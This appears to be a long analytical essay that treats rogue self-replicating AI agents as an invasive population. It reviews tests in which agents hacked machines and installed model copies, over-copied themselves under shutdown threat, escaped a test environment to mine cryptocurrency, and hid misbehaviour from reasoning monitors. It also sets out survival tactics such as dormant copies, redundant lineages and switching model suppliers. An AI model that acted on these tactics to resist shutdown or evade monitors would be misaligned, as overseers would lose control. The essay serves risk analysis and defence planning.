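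Officials would also have to work out what they were dealing with. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US officials facing a global cyberattack, and identifying who was behind it emerged as a key need. According to RAND's full account, participants learned only about a week into the game that the culprits were uncontrolled AI agents spreading through the world's digital infrastructure. The delay was scripted, so it doesn't show how long a real investigation would take.

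In mid-2026, agents were still poor at some of the skills they would need to avoid removal. METR, which tests what AI systems can do, found in its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) that they were significantly weaker at tasks that required stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. This weakness helps defenders, but they can't count on it lasting a decade, let alone a century.

Agents could also have a dormant reserve, which corncockle lacked because so few of its seeds survived in the soil. Gruetzemacher warns that a hostile system might leave inactive copies on scattered devices, to restart once people relaxed emergency measures. Gruetzemacher therefore separates containing an AI, which stops it from operating freely, from neutralising it, which must happen before people restore normal service. A single surviving copy might rebuild the population, as a few dozen rats did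 on Henderson Island.

Eradicating rogue agents, like eradicating rats, would also require preventing new arrivals, which openly released weights make very hard. Even if defenders removed every rogue agent, someone could download the same model the next day and start another, on purpose or through carelessness. Controlling agents without eradicating them would be much easier, as it is with rats.

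Vermeer also considers fighting rogue agents with other software. One kind, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself from machine to machine and use up the computing power the rogue AI needs. Vermeer compares this to releasing an invasive pest into an ecosystem. In the terms of the Baltimore rat experiments, it would lower the carrying capacity and not just the number of agents. Another kind would find the rogue AI and delete it. Its owners could give it whole data centres, which would be an advantage over a rogue AI that had to use whatever machines it could find. Both ideas are speculative, and people could lose control of this software too.

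### Shared failures and scattered refuges

How long agents could survive selective removal would depend on where they ran. Barnett reports that relatively few large data centres hold the vast majority of the world's AI computing power. These data centres would be the richest habitat for agents, but also the easiest for people to search.

Suppose a population has 10,000 working copies of its weights, of which 9,900 are in rented accounts at three cloud companies and 100 are on private machines. If the three companies closed the accounts on the same day, the population would shrink by 99%, and its survival would depend on the 100 private copies. If all the agents instead relied on one company's model over the internet, that company could end the population by itself, however many computers the agents were using.

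The chip makers are also a shared point of failure, but their loss would take much longer to affect the agents. If their plants stopped for good, the agents would keep running at first, but over the following decades the chips in private machines and data centres alike would wear out. Governments could not use this against the agents without giving up new computers themselves. The danger to the agents would come from a war or an economic collapse that ended chip production for other reasons, much as the end of Roman trade may have ended the black rat's hold on the north.

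Private machines are the most obvious refuge. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says that an AI that has spread to personal computers would be much harder to shut down than one confined to data centres, and that tracking it down could be effectively impossible. These machines can run only modest models today, but they may be able to run more capable ones in future. Barnett cites estimates that the computing power needed to train a model to a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Those estimates cover only training, but more efficient models have often been smaller too, which makes them easier to run.

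Other refuges are political. Barnett worries about smuggled chips that appear in no records, military data centres that governments won't open to inspectors, and states that refuse to take part in any agreement. A government that expected restrictions might also stockpile chips. Agents that had disappeared from cooperating countries could return from such places, as black rats returned to northern Europe from the south. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that once agents have spread across many organisations, no single party has the authority to shut them all down, and copies that a company believes it has retired may still be running. Barnett classes the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse.

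Scattered machines can still share the same flaws. Hundreds of millions of computers share an operating system, and its maker can send a security update to most of them within weeks. If the agents all got in through the same flaw, one update could shut them out nearly everywhere, except on machines that nobody updates.

Rogue agents hiding on private machines would have to keep copying themselves to new ones to last a century. If a computer lasts five years, a line of copies would have to move about 20 times in that period. With a 90% chance of success at each move, a single line would have only a 12% chance of surviving. With ten independent lines, the chance that at least one survived would be 73%. The agents would therefore have to copy themselves to more machines than they needed to run.

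## Copying speed and versatility in AI agents

The agents hiding on private machines needed to move about once every five years. In laboratory tests, agents have copied themselves in under an hour. Of the three traits, AI agents therefore seem most likely to have rapid reproduction, although the tests made copying much easier than it would be outside the laboratory.

### Palisade's copying tests

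Palisade Research, a security research group, tested whether AI agents could break into another computer and set up a working copy of an AI model there without human help (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). The researchers counted a run as successful if the new copy answered requests, even if it made no further copies. The success rates below exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

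| Model | Refused | Tried | Made a working copy | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 0 | 36 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 37 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 42 | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 46 | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 77 | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 1 | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 0 | 31 | 4 | 13% |
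| Qwen3.6-27B | 11 | 48 | 16 | 33% |

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 the following February, so the rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year. Nearly all of the improvement came in the steps after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target machine in all 36 runs but moved the model's files there in eight. Opus 4.6 took full control in 35 runs and moved the files in all 35.

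The 81% is Claude's success rate at installing a Qwen model, not at copying itself. The Claude and GPT agents all installed Qwen because their own weights stay on their developers' servers, out of the agents' reach. Only the Qwen agents, whose weights the Chinese company Alibaba has published, reproduced in anything like the biological sense, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time. Counting refusals as failures cuts GPT-5.4's rate from 33% to 15%. Refusals are weak protection with open models, however, because people can retrain such a model to stop refusing.

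Palisade also tested whether a copy could make another copy. Given one instruction, a Qwen3.6-27B agent on a machine in Canada copied itself to a machine in the United States. The American copy made one in Finland, and the Finnish copy made one in India. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes. This run proves that such a chain is possible but is little evidence of how often one would succeed. In separate tests of the largest Qwen model, the success rate was 19% at the first machine, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. At those rates, with one try at each step, a chain of three would have about one chance in a thousand of succeeding.

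All the targets were easy. Palisade's researchers deliberately gave each machine a weakness and none of the defences a real company might have, and they told the agents which machine to attack. Every target also had chips powerful enough to run the model. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would probably be finding machines that are both powerful and vulnerable, but they didn't test whether the agents could do this.

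Outside experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less alarmed than readers might expect from the headline figures. Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, considered the break-ins fairly standard and worried more about criminals using such agents than about agents acting alone. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School called the system "a worm with a planner attached", a worm being a small program that copies itself from machine to machine. Watkins argued that large models are too big to spread like ordinary worms.

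The objection about size is a good one for the largest models. Even the 119 gigabytes of Qwen3.5-122B would stand out on an ordinary office network. But Qwen3.6-27B is smaller, runs on a single data-centre chip and succeeded more often. Large transfers are also routine at companies that work with AI, which are most likely to own suitable chips. A population that criminals released and then lost control of would be just as rogue as one that started by itself.

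### How soon the machines would run out

The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* gives an average of about 50 minutes per copy in the four-country chain. If an agent and all its descendants each made another copy every 50 minutes, one agent would become 1,048,576 after 20 doublings, or 16 hours and 40 minutes.

The population would still grow quickly if most attempts failed. If a third succeeded, and a failure also took 50 minutes, it would reach a million in 40 hours. At a success rate of 6%, it would take a little over eight days.

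Long before then, the agents would probably run out of machines. Nobody knows how many they could capture. Air and colleagues say that only a small share of the servers open to the internet have suitable chips, but they give no number. Suppose agents could break into 10,000 machines. If every attempt succeeded, they would fill them in about 11 hours. At a 6% success rate, this would take about five and a half days. Growth would slow a little near the end, and the population would then stay at 10,000 until the number of available machines changed.

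The growth rate, *r*, and the carrying capacity, *K*, therefore need separate estimates, and Palisade's tests provide evidence almost entirely about *r*. Palisade also built a public simulator that assumes an unlimited supply of targets, in which Claude Opus produces 13,000 copies in 12 hours. The Decoder reports that the researchers regard this result as an upper limit.

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) give a better clue to *K* in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. They let an AI-driven worm run for seven days in an isolated network of 33 machines, which they had set up with common security weaknesses. Over 15 trials, it copied itself to an average of 20.4 machines. If every copy had made another every 50 minutes, the worm would have filled the network in less than five hours. It evidently had time to copy itself to every machine but couldn't get into all of them, even in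 a network built to be vulnerable.

Speed would still help the agents recover. Suppose defenders delete 99% of the 10,000 copies but leave the machines as vulnerable as before. The remaining 100 copies could refill the machines in under six hours, whereas Baltimore's rats needed months to recover from poisoning. If the defenders instead repaired 99% of the machines, the population could not exceed 100, however fast the agents copied themselves. As in Baltimore, reducing *K* has a more lasting effect than reducing *N*.

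Defenders might also start late. Air and colleagues cite a median of ten days for organisations to detect an intrusion. By then, a population growing at any of these rates would have filled every machine it could reach.

### Obtaining machines and keeping them

A lasting population would have to do more than break in and install a model. In 2025, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, which divides replication into four abilities: obtaining a model's weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing copies on new machines, and persisting there without coming back under human control.

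AISI tested seven models on 20 groups of tasks, simulating services such as payment companies where possible. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups, or on nine when AISI counted only the hardest versions of the tasks. These scores are generous because a model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten attempts. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass slightly more than half the time.

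In ecological terms, the models were better at arriving than at establishing themselves. They were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, but they failed completely at the identity checks required for ordinary financial services and struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives later results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. These two were still better at obtaining money and computing power than at installing copies and keeping access to the machines. AISI thought the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

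Palisade's results suggest that models have since become much better at installing copies, at least on weak targets. Persistence matters most for lasting a century, but there is less recent evidence about it. AISI had not announced a newer replication score on its blog by late October 2026. METR found in June that agents were still poor at stealth, which suggests that persistence remained a weakness.

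### Copying without instructions

Palisade's agents copied models because the researchers told them to. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested whether agents would make copies without being told to. It compared 21 models, counting a few twice because they were tested with reasoning mode on and off. Each agent ran as an online service on a group of machines and could start more instances of it.

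The agents faced two situations, with ten trials of each. In one, demand rose and the agent had to keep the service responding quickly. In the other, an automatic process kept shutting instances down, and the agent had to keep the service available. The instructions didn't mention copying.

More than half of the models tended to make more copies than the task required. But how a model behaved when demand rose poorly predicted how it behaved under the threat of shutdown. Qwen-2.5-72b made too many copies in every trial when demand rose, but in none under the threat of shutdown. Claude Sonnet 4 never made too many when demand rose, but did so in nine trials out of ten under the threat of shutdown.

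Extra copies within the original service helped only temporarily, because the automatic process kept removing them. To keep running, an agent had to start a separate service. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports in its full results that only seven of the 21 models ever did so.

This is weak evidence that the models wanted to survive. Starting more instances is the normal way to keep a busy service running, and the agents had the access to do it. Agents based on company-run models such as Claude also copied only a program that called the model over the internet. When Zhang and colleagues forbade the agents to use the shared machines' resources, OpenAI's o4-mini made copies in two of ten trials, down from nine. When the researchers added a threat of shutdown, the model made copies in three, a difference that could easily be chance.

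AISI reported in December 2025 that it had no evidence of models replicating spontaneously. The Shanghai results are consistent with this, because the task gave the agents a reason to copy themselves. The results suggest that a rogue population could begin with an ordinary instruction to keep something running, even if no agent had reproduction as a goal.

### Four kinds of versatility

Generalism covers several abilities in both animals and AI agents. An agent can have a wide range of skills, run on many kinds of hardware, draw on several sources of income, or switch from one underlying model to another.

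Current models have a wide range of skills. The worm built by Guan and colleagues spread across Linux and Windows machines and small internet-connected devices, even though its model could run on one graphics chip. It also exploited three security flaws that became public only after the model's training had ended. A single security update would have blocked only one of its routes. But copies of one model lack the same skills. If the model can't pass an identity check, 10,000 copies probably can't either.

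The range of suitable hardware is much narrower. Qwen3.6-27B needs a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, and Qwen3.5-122B needs two stronger chips that together rent for $5 to $8 an hour. In the worm experiment, weak machines sent their questions to captured machines with powerful chips. This let the worm spread to more machines but gave it little extra safety, since a weak machine that lost contact with every powerful one could no longer run the agent.

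Smaller models could change this. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, reports Anthropic's warning that cheap, freely available models may be months away from spreading on their own to devices such as smart TVs and ovens. If so, the carrying capacity for rogue agents could rise enormously. Bonifacic (2026), in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?*, considers the threat less new than it seems. Ordinary malware has infected household devices for years.

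An agent that rents its computing also needs an income. Running one copy of Qwen3.6-27B all year at $1 to $2 an hour would cost roughly $9,000 to $18,000. Agents that steal their computing need less money. The essay *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026) lists ways people have tried to make agents pay for themselves, including prediction markets, freelance work and new cryptocurrency tokens. Many of these attempts fail. Live Science also mentions an experimental agent, from researchers linked to Alibaba, that broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

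An AI agent that receives freelance fees, donations and trading profits through one payment company effectively has a single source of income, because losing access to that company would cut off all three. Similarly, the house sparrow lives on farms, in gardens and on streets, but all of these habitats depend on people.

### Agents that borrow a model

Animals have no close equivalent to an AI agent's ability to switch models. An agent's instructions and memory are separate from the model that processes them, so the agent can switch from one company's model to another's. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes agents that would copy only their instructions and memory, and use whatever model they could access.

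The essay's main example is OpenClaw, a free program for running AI agents that became popular in early 2026. The text files that distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another total about 50 kilobytes, while the files of the language model Qwen3.5-122B are more than two million times as large. Copying can be harmless, as when an owner asks an agent to set up a second copy of itself on a rented server. The agent becomes rogue if the owner stops watching it and it continues on its own.

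| | Agent that carries its own weights | Agent that borrows a model |
|---|---|---|
| What it copies | Weights, program, instructions and memory | Mainly instructions and memory |
| Size of the copy | About 100 gigabytes for a mid-sized model, a terabyte for the largest open ones | Usually under a megabyte |
| Time needed | 30 to 60 minutes in Palisade's tests | About a second for the files, plus time to set up the program |
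| Machines it can use | Those with powerful enough chips | Almost any |
| What it must keep obtaining | Powerful chips, rented or stolen | A cheap server and access to a model |
| Who could cut off every copy | No single company | The companies that supply the models, if all of them acted |

The carrying capacity for agents that borrow a model would depend on how many accounts they could open and how much model use they could pay for or steal. The number of suitable computers would hardly limit their population. Like German cockroaches, they would be flexible only within a narrow habitat.

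Being able to switch between model suppliers helps rogue agents only if the suppliers don't all block them at once. Suppose three companies offer a good enough model, and each has a 90% chance of finding and blocking the agents. A population that depends on one company has a 10% chance of surviving. A population that can use all three has a 27% chance if the companies succeed or fail independently. If the companies share their methods so closely that they all succeed or all fail, the chance falls back to 10%.

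An agent could also lose some of its abilities when it switches models. In Palisade's tests, success rates on much the same task ranged from 0% to 81% depending on the model. An agent that lost its best supplier might keep its memory and instructions but no longer be able to copy itself, or its new model might often refuse to help.

The agents hardest to stop would probably combine the two designs, borrowing a strong model while they could and falling back on an open model that they ran themselves. The open model need not be far behind. In mid-2026, AISI found that two leading open models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

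*Personality Self-Replicators* predicts that agents that copy only text will become a problem sooner than agents that copy weights, because copying text takes much less skill. It also predicts that text-copying agents will do less harm, roughly comparable to that of computer viruses. The essay appeared in March 2026, and results that Palisade published two months later make the difference in difficulty look smaller.

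### Could people eradicate them?

Eradicating rats requires putting every breeding rat at risk, removing rats faster than they breed, and keeping new ones out. *Personality Self-Replicators* suggests four ways to shut down the agents it describes. Hosting companies could switch off their servers, model companies could refuse their requests, financial companies could cut off their money, and defenders could exploit flaws in the agents' own software.

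If agents carried their own weights, it would be harder to put every one of them at risk than every rat on an island, because nobody can inspect every private computer. Agents that borrow a model would be easier to reach because they can't do anything without sending requests to it, much as Alberta's rats couldn't easily survive the winter away from farm buildings. But a model company would still have to distinguish rogue agents from its customers' agents. Inactive copies would also be hard to find, because they send no requests and a 50-kilobyte file could sit unnoticed almost anywhere.

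A population of agents that doubles every 50 minutes shrinks only if defenders remove more than half of it in that time, whereas sewer rats increase by about 3% a week. But such growth requires a supply of free machines or accounts, which defenders can reduce in many places at once by repairing weaknesses or blocking access to models. Trappers also spend more time on each rat as rats become scarce, while a cloud company that scans all its accounts automatically spends about the same whether it is looking for 10,000 agents or ten.

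Because open weights are so widely available, keeping new agents out would be much harder than keeping rats off a remote island. Some people may even want to release them. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes one developer who was eager to create and release self-replicating agents. It also discusses Emotet, a malicious program. Police in eight countries seized servers and made arrests in a joint operation against Emotet in 2021, but it was spreading again within a year.

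Eradicating rogue AI agents from one organisation's network is more realistic than eradicating them from the whole internet, just as rats are easier to clear from an island than from a city. If the network has few outside connections, its owner can inspect every machine, shut them all down together and check whatever comes in afterwards, much as inspectors check ships bound for South Georgia.

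## Whether rogue AI agents would adapt or be replaced

To last a century, a population of rogue agents would have to survive many generations of security software and newer AI models. City rats survived warfarin because some inherited resistance to it. In North American ports, brown rats replaced most of the black rats. Rogue agents might also adapt or be replaced, but they could change in ways that rats can't.

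### Why exact copies don't adapt

Natural selection needs individuals that reproduce, differences between them that affect how many offspring they leave, and offspring that inherit those differences. The rats that resisted warfarin met all three conditions.

Natural selection cannot act on copies of a model's weights if the copies are all identical, and computers can copy files exactly and check the result. Suppose a security scan deletes 95% of 10,000 identical agents. The 500 survivors were lucky or were on machines that the scan missed, but they are no better at hiding than the agents it deleted. If they spread back to 10,000 similar machines, the same scan should again delete about 95%. Similarly, the rats that survived the poisoning of Henderson Island showed no sign of resistance.

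Selection could still favour one model over another. If people released five kinds of rogue agent, the kind that hid best might eventually outnumber the rest. Once it had replaced them, selection would have no differences left to act on.

But besides its weights, an agent has instructions, memory and tools that can change while it runs, and if it copies those files, its copies inherit the changes. In Crawley and Tanaka's model, a population also grows without copying when agents recruit AI systems that are already running.

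Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, list five properties that regulators should look for in an AI system:

- It can start new instances of itself.
- Its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions.
- Something varies them, such as rewriting or retraining.
- Some variants do better than others, for instance by earning more or by evading controls.
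- It can act on the outside world through browsers, cloud accounts or robots.

Their test for a system is "Can this system become a lineage?", which is separate from how capable it is. The agents described earlier that copy only their instructions and memory could plausibly have all five properties. Two copies would start to differ as soon as they worked on different tasks. Nobody has measured whether these differences would affect survival enough for selection to matter.

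### Breeding and going feral

In 2026, *PNAS* published an exchange about how close AI is to evolving outside human control. In the opening paper, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and human control erodes.

Fears about the ecosystem scenario come partly from older experiments with digital life. The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* describes one of them, Tierra, which the ecologist Tom Ray built more than 30 years ago. Small self-copying programs competed for memory and processing time, and Ray gave them no goal. Some evolved into parasites that saved effort by using their neighbours' copying code. Hosts then evolved resistance, and new parasites evolved to exploit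 the first ones.

Müller and colleagues also doubt that breeding would keep AI under control. Farmers breed cows for milk, which doesn't help a cow escape, but developers breed AI for cognitive ability, which is largely what lets people control animals. In their later reply to Boudry, Müller and colleagues add that developers can test only how a complex system behaves, so the tests may miss a rare but catastrophic failure.

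Their most relevant argument about how long rogue agents would last is that any measure against evolving AI that is less than completely effective will select for agents that can evade it, just as antibiotics that kill most bacteria leave the resistant ones to multiply. The argument is sound if the agents vary in how well they evade the measure and their copies inherit the difference. It fails if the copies are identical, as the security scan example shows.

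The philosopher Maarten Boudry replies in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* that today's AI is domesticated. *The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, had already criticised the idea that natural selection would give advanced AI a drive to survive and dominate. Companies, customers and regulators all favour obedient, helpful systems, and developers retrain models that misbehave. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that repeatedly rewrites its own code, keeps the versions that do best on coding tests chosen by people. Boudry writes in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction.

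Müller and colleagues object that once developers publish a model's weights, nobody controls its reproduction centrally, because hobbyists, criminals and competitors can all copy and modify it. Boudry answers that this is still selective breeding, even if many people are doing it. Thousands of people bred dogs without a common plan and produced many breeds, few of them dangerous. If a criminal breeds AI to evade filters, the harm comes from the criminal's intentions rather than blind evolution.

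This distinction matters for explaining an AI's behaviour, but less for predicting how long the AI would last. An agent that a criminal had bred for evasion would be just as hard to remove after the criminal lost control of it. Boudry's other example, that chess programs have far surpassed human players without becoming harder to control, is less convincing because a chess program can only choose moves.

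Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), a commentary on the original paper, argues that AI already meets the conditions for evolution because people copy models, the models vary, and people reuse the ones that perform well. That is true, but the process it describes is breeding, since people choose which models to reuse.

In their reply, Müller and colleagues argue mainly from precaution. They want regulation before anyone is certain of the danger, because experts disagree about it and the worst outcome is the collapse of society. They also cite Palisade's copying tests as a sign that the threat is close, but the tests are weaker evidence than Müller and colleagues suggest, because the researchers told the agents to copy a model.

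Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that precaution does harm too, and blames it for keeping people from nuclear power and genetically modified crops that would have saved lives. Boudry also denies that language models deceive people in the biological sense. A moth with false eyes on its wings leaves more offspring if the trick works, whereas a deployed model gains nothing from misleading a user. But an agent that had to fool a cloud company to keep its account would gain from deception.

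The two sides still agree on most of the important points. Boudry thinks it plausible that some AI will eventually go feral, by accident or through malice, and accepts that eradicating it completely would probably be very hard. Both sides want to ban the release of self-replicating agents. They disagree about how soon an AI could go feral and how much harm it would do.

### What computer viruses show

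Boudry expects limited harm mainly because of the history of computer viruses. Some viruses alter their own code to avoid detection, yet defenders have always caught up long before a virus infected every computer. A comment on Boudry's newsletter calls this a natural experiment that has run on billions of machines since the 1980s.

The experiment is good evidence that self-copying software doesn't inevitably take over, but it is also evidence that such software can last. A large industry has tried for four decades to get rid of viruses and has not succeeded. Individual viruses usually fade as people replace or repair the systems they infect, but malicious software as a whole has lasted because criminals keep writing new viruses.

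Computer viruses are an imperfect guide to AI agents. A virus that disguises its code still breaks in by the same route until a programmer gives it a new one. An agent that can exploit newly published flaws by itself, as Guan and colleagues' worm did, could keep finding ways in after its creators lost interest.

### When control rewards evasion

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models what happens when people restrict an AI system because they judge that it is working for itself. In the model, weak penalties don't stop this behaviour. If the judgements are sometimes wrong, very strong penalties can favour systems that evade control or only appear to comply.

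An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a company tests its agents and deletes some copies of those it flags. The tests flag 90% of the agents that put their resources into copying themselves, but also 10% of the obedient ones. They never flag a third kind of agent, which spends effort on avoiding them. The table gives the average number of copies each kind leaves in the next generation.

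| Share of a flagged agent's copies deleted | Self-copying | Obedient | Evasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.40 |
| Half | 1.10 | 1.43 | 1.40 |
| All | 0.20 | 1.35 | 1.40 |

Obedient agents do best only under the moderate penalty. If the tests wrongly flagged 5% of them instead of 10%, they would also do best under the severe penalty, so better testing is safer than harsher punishment.

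Something similar has happened in training. Lo and Zhao cite research in which developers penalised models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models kept misbehaving but hid it.

The same model also suggests how selection could favour agents that help people. Agents that share weights and data centres can all fail together, and may then need people to restart them. If people restart the helpful ones first, helpfulness improves an agent's chances of recovering from such a failure, even though it leaves fewer resources for copying. Mice don't have this advantage, because people don't reintroduce them after a local population dies out.

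The insurance works only if people can tell which agents help them and the agents can't restart themselves. Lo and Zhao find that selection doesn't favour any helpfulness when people's judgement is too poor or the agents are too self-sufficient. Rogue agents would probably fail the first condition, because an agent that hides from people can't earn their help. A few might be useful enough for a server's owner to leave them alone, but most would do better by hiding.

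### Language models that evolved

*Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) provides the best evidence on whether language models can evolve. Hintze tried several ways for a model to reproduce. In the simplest experiment, the model had learned to write out a short program when given the prompt "Let there be life!" Running the program built a new model and trained it to write out the same program, so any mistake in the text became a mutation.

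The first such program was 1,791 bytes long, about a page of text, and the model it trained had 1.2 million parameters, far fewer than a modern chatbot has. Over three generations, about 70% of the offspring were exact copies. Every mutation was fatal, because almost any change to a computer program breaks it. When Hintze added comments to the program, which don't affect how it runs, mutations in them passed from parent to offspring.

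| What the parent passed on | What varied | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Its weights, exactly | Nothing | It can multiply but can't evolve |
| A program that trains the offspring | Mistakes in writing out the program | Exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92% of offspring in 16 generations |
| A similar program that also contained a strategy for a simple game | Mainly the strategy, which training deliberately varied | Perfect play after 107 steps |
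| Its weights, with random changes | The weights | Slight improvement, then a stall; many populations died out |
| A program and samples of its own writing | Mistakes in the program and gaps in what the offspring learned | The program survived almost intact, but most of the parent's ability did not |

The second experiment in the table demonstrates selection. A hundred poor copiers shared a limited amount of computing power, and those that copied themselves accurately and with little computation left more working offspring. Two mutations spread through the whole population. One made the offspring's model slightly larger, and the other made it learn faster. In an earlier version, Hintze had rewarded speed alone. A mutant that barely trained its offspring took over in the 17th generation, and the population died out in the next because those offspring couldn't reproduce.

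Anything that selection did not act on decayed. One lineage carried a short story in its program and lost first the title and then words, until the text had shrunk by 40%. Another carried 100 facts, and after 300 steps it answered 84 of the questions about them correctly. A rogue lineage that evolved this way might keep its ability to spread but lose much of what had made it useful or dangerous.

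The models depended heavily on their surroundings. A test environment, which Hintze calls the box, ran the programs, trained the offspring, prompted them to write and supplied all the computing power. An advanced AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, had written the original programs. In the game experiment, the box also scored each strategy and picked the best, which is breeding in Müller and colleagues' terms. The competition for computing power was closer to an ecosystem, though with fixed rules.

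When the weights themselves mutated at the highest rate, most populations died out because damage accumulated faster than selection removed it. Twelve survived by disabling the line of code that caused mutations, after which they made perfect copies and stopped evolving. Selection generally favours accurate copying, because most mutations do harm. Unlike organisms, software can copy itself perfectly, so a population of agents might also evolve to stop mutating and then evolve no further.

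Hintze also tested a real language model, Qwen3-0.6B, by using samples of its writing to train a newly built model. After about two days on a powerful data-centre chip, the offspring kept about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Training 100 offspring to a higher standard would take about four and a half years on one high-end home graphics card. Large models are therefore unlikely to evolve this way soon, but tiny ones could, and Hintze warns that someone could already breed a small replicator to exploit a security flaw.

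### Changing on purpose

Agents may be able to adapt without waiting for lucky mistakes. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways for a population to adapt to a changed environment. Under Darwinian evolution, individuals that already have the right behaviour gradually outnumber the others. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals also learn and pass on what they learn. Under what Lo and Zhao call agent-directed evolution, each individual also designs several variants of itself, tests them and keeps the best.

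If learning works well enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest in their model and Darwinian evolution is the slowest. Darwinian evolution is slow because a useful variant must first become common. Suppose one agent in a million can get past a new defence, and the ratio of such agents to the rest doubles each generation. They would make up half the population after 20 generations. If no agent has the ability, the population never adapts. An agent that worked out the solution could instead send it to every other agent the same day.

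Agents could also borrow solutions from people. Open Forum compares this to how bacteria can pick up resistance genes from unrelated bacteria. A language model could work out which ability it lacked and find code for it on the internet.

An agent that changes itself deliberately can still improve at the wrong thing. In the model, an agent that judges its variants by a faulty test moves further from what it needs, and it does so faster when it tests more variants. A rogue agent couldn't easily test its disguises against real defenders without alerting them. If it practised on a copy of last year's security software instead, it might become very good at evading that version without getting better at evading the current one.

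These results are mathematical, and nobody has tested them on agents in the wild. They do suggest that agents could adapt much faster than rats adapted to warfarin.

### Newer models as competitors

Adaptation might still be too slow if much better models kept arriving. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $10,000 this year would cost about $770 next year and $59 the year after.

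An old agent would get only part of this 13-fold fall in cost. Some of the fall comes from cheaper chips and better software, which help old models too. But much of it probably comes from newer models that do the same work with less computing, and an agent that carries its own weights doesn't benefit from those models unless it changes its weights.

An old agent that had to cover its own costs would therefore go broke. Suppose it earns twice what it spends on computing, its costs stay the same, and customers pay in proportion to the cost of the cheapest suitable AI. If that cost fell as fast as benchmark costs, the agent's income would halve in just over three months, and it would then run at a loss. Real prices would probably fall more slowly, but an agent with a fixed model could hardly compete for decades.

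An agent that stole its computing wouldn't have to be cheap to run, but it would have to keep defenders and newer rogue agents from taking its machines. Some ordinary malware already removes rival programs from the computers it infects. A newer agent could do the same, then fix the flaw that had let both of them in. This would resemble the brown rat's takeover but could take only days.

Old agents might survive where newer ones didn't go, as black rats did in parts of Virginia and Louisiana. The best new models won't fit on weak machines, but developers keep improving small models too, so a newer small model could displace an older one there. Machines that hardly anything reaches, such as an old server whose owner has forgotten it, would be safer refuges.

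Unlike a black rat, an agent could become its competitor by downloading a newer open model, giving it the old instructions and memory, and deleting the old weights. Something close to this has already happened in Palisade's tests, where the Claude and GPT agents installed a Qwen model instead of copying themselves. Downloading a model would be far easier than retraining the agent's own weights, which would need suitable data and much more computing. The agent could also teach a new model from scratch, but Hintze's results suggest that this would lose most of what the old one knew.

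If a rogue agent upgraded to a new model, that model might refuse to help or report the agent to the server's owner. An agent that kept its old model running until it had tested the new one would have a better chance of surviving. Over many upgrades, the surviving lineages would be those whose instructions worked with almost any model.

Upgrading would also make rogue agents depend on people to keep publishing better models. If developers stopped releasing weights, agents that relied on them would be stuck with the last open model while defenders moved on to better ones. Like farmers who cleaned their seed, developers could stop without giving up anything they needed themselves, though people who use open models would lose a lot.

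After several upgrades, none of the original software might remain. If each version had set up the next and passed on its memory, it would be reasonable to call them one lasting population. If the old agents had died out and people had released new ones, they would be a succession of short-lived populations, as with black and brown rats in Charleston, though the owner of an infected server would see little difference between the two cases.

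### Where animals are a poor guide

*The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) derives three indicators of AI risk from models of populations and ecosystems. Such indicators are useful only where agents behave enough like the organisms in the models, and in several respects they might not.

Animals breed whenever they can, because those that didn't left no descendants. An agent might never try to copy itself, or might stop when it finished a task. A cautious agent might also keep its numbers low to avoid attention. If agents chose how many copies to make, growth rate and carrying capacity would be poor predictors of their population. An agent might also read about a new defence and move before it took effect, whereas rats can't prepare for a poison that nobody has laid yet.

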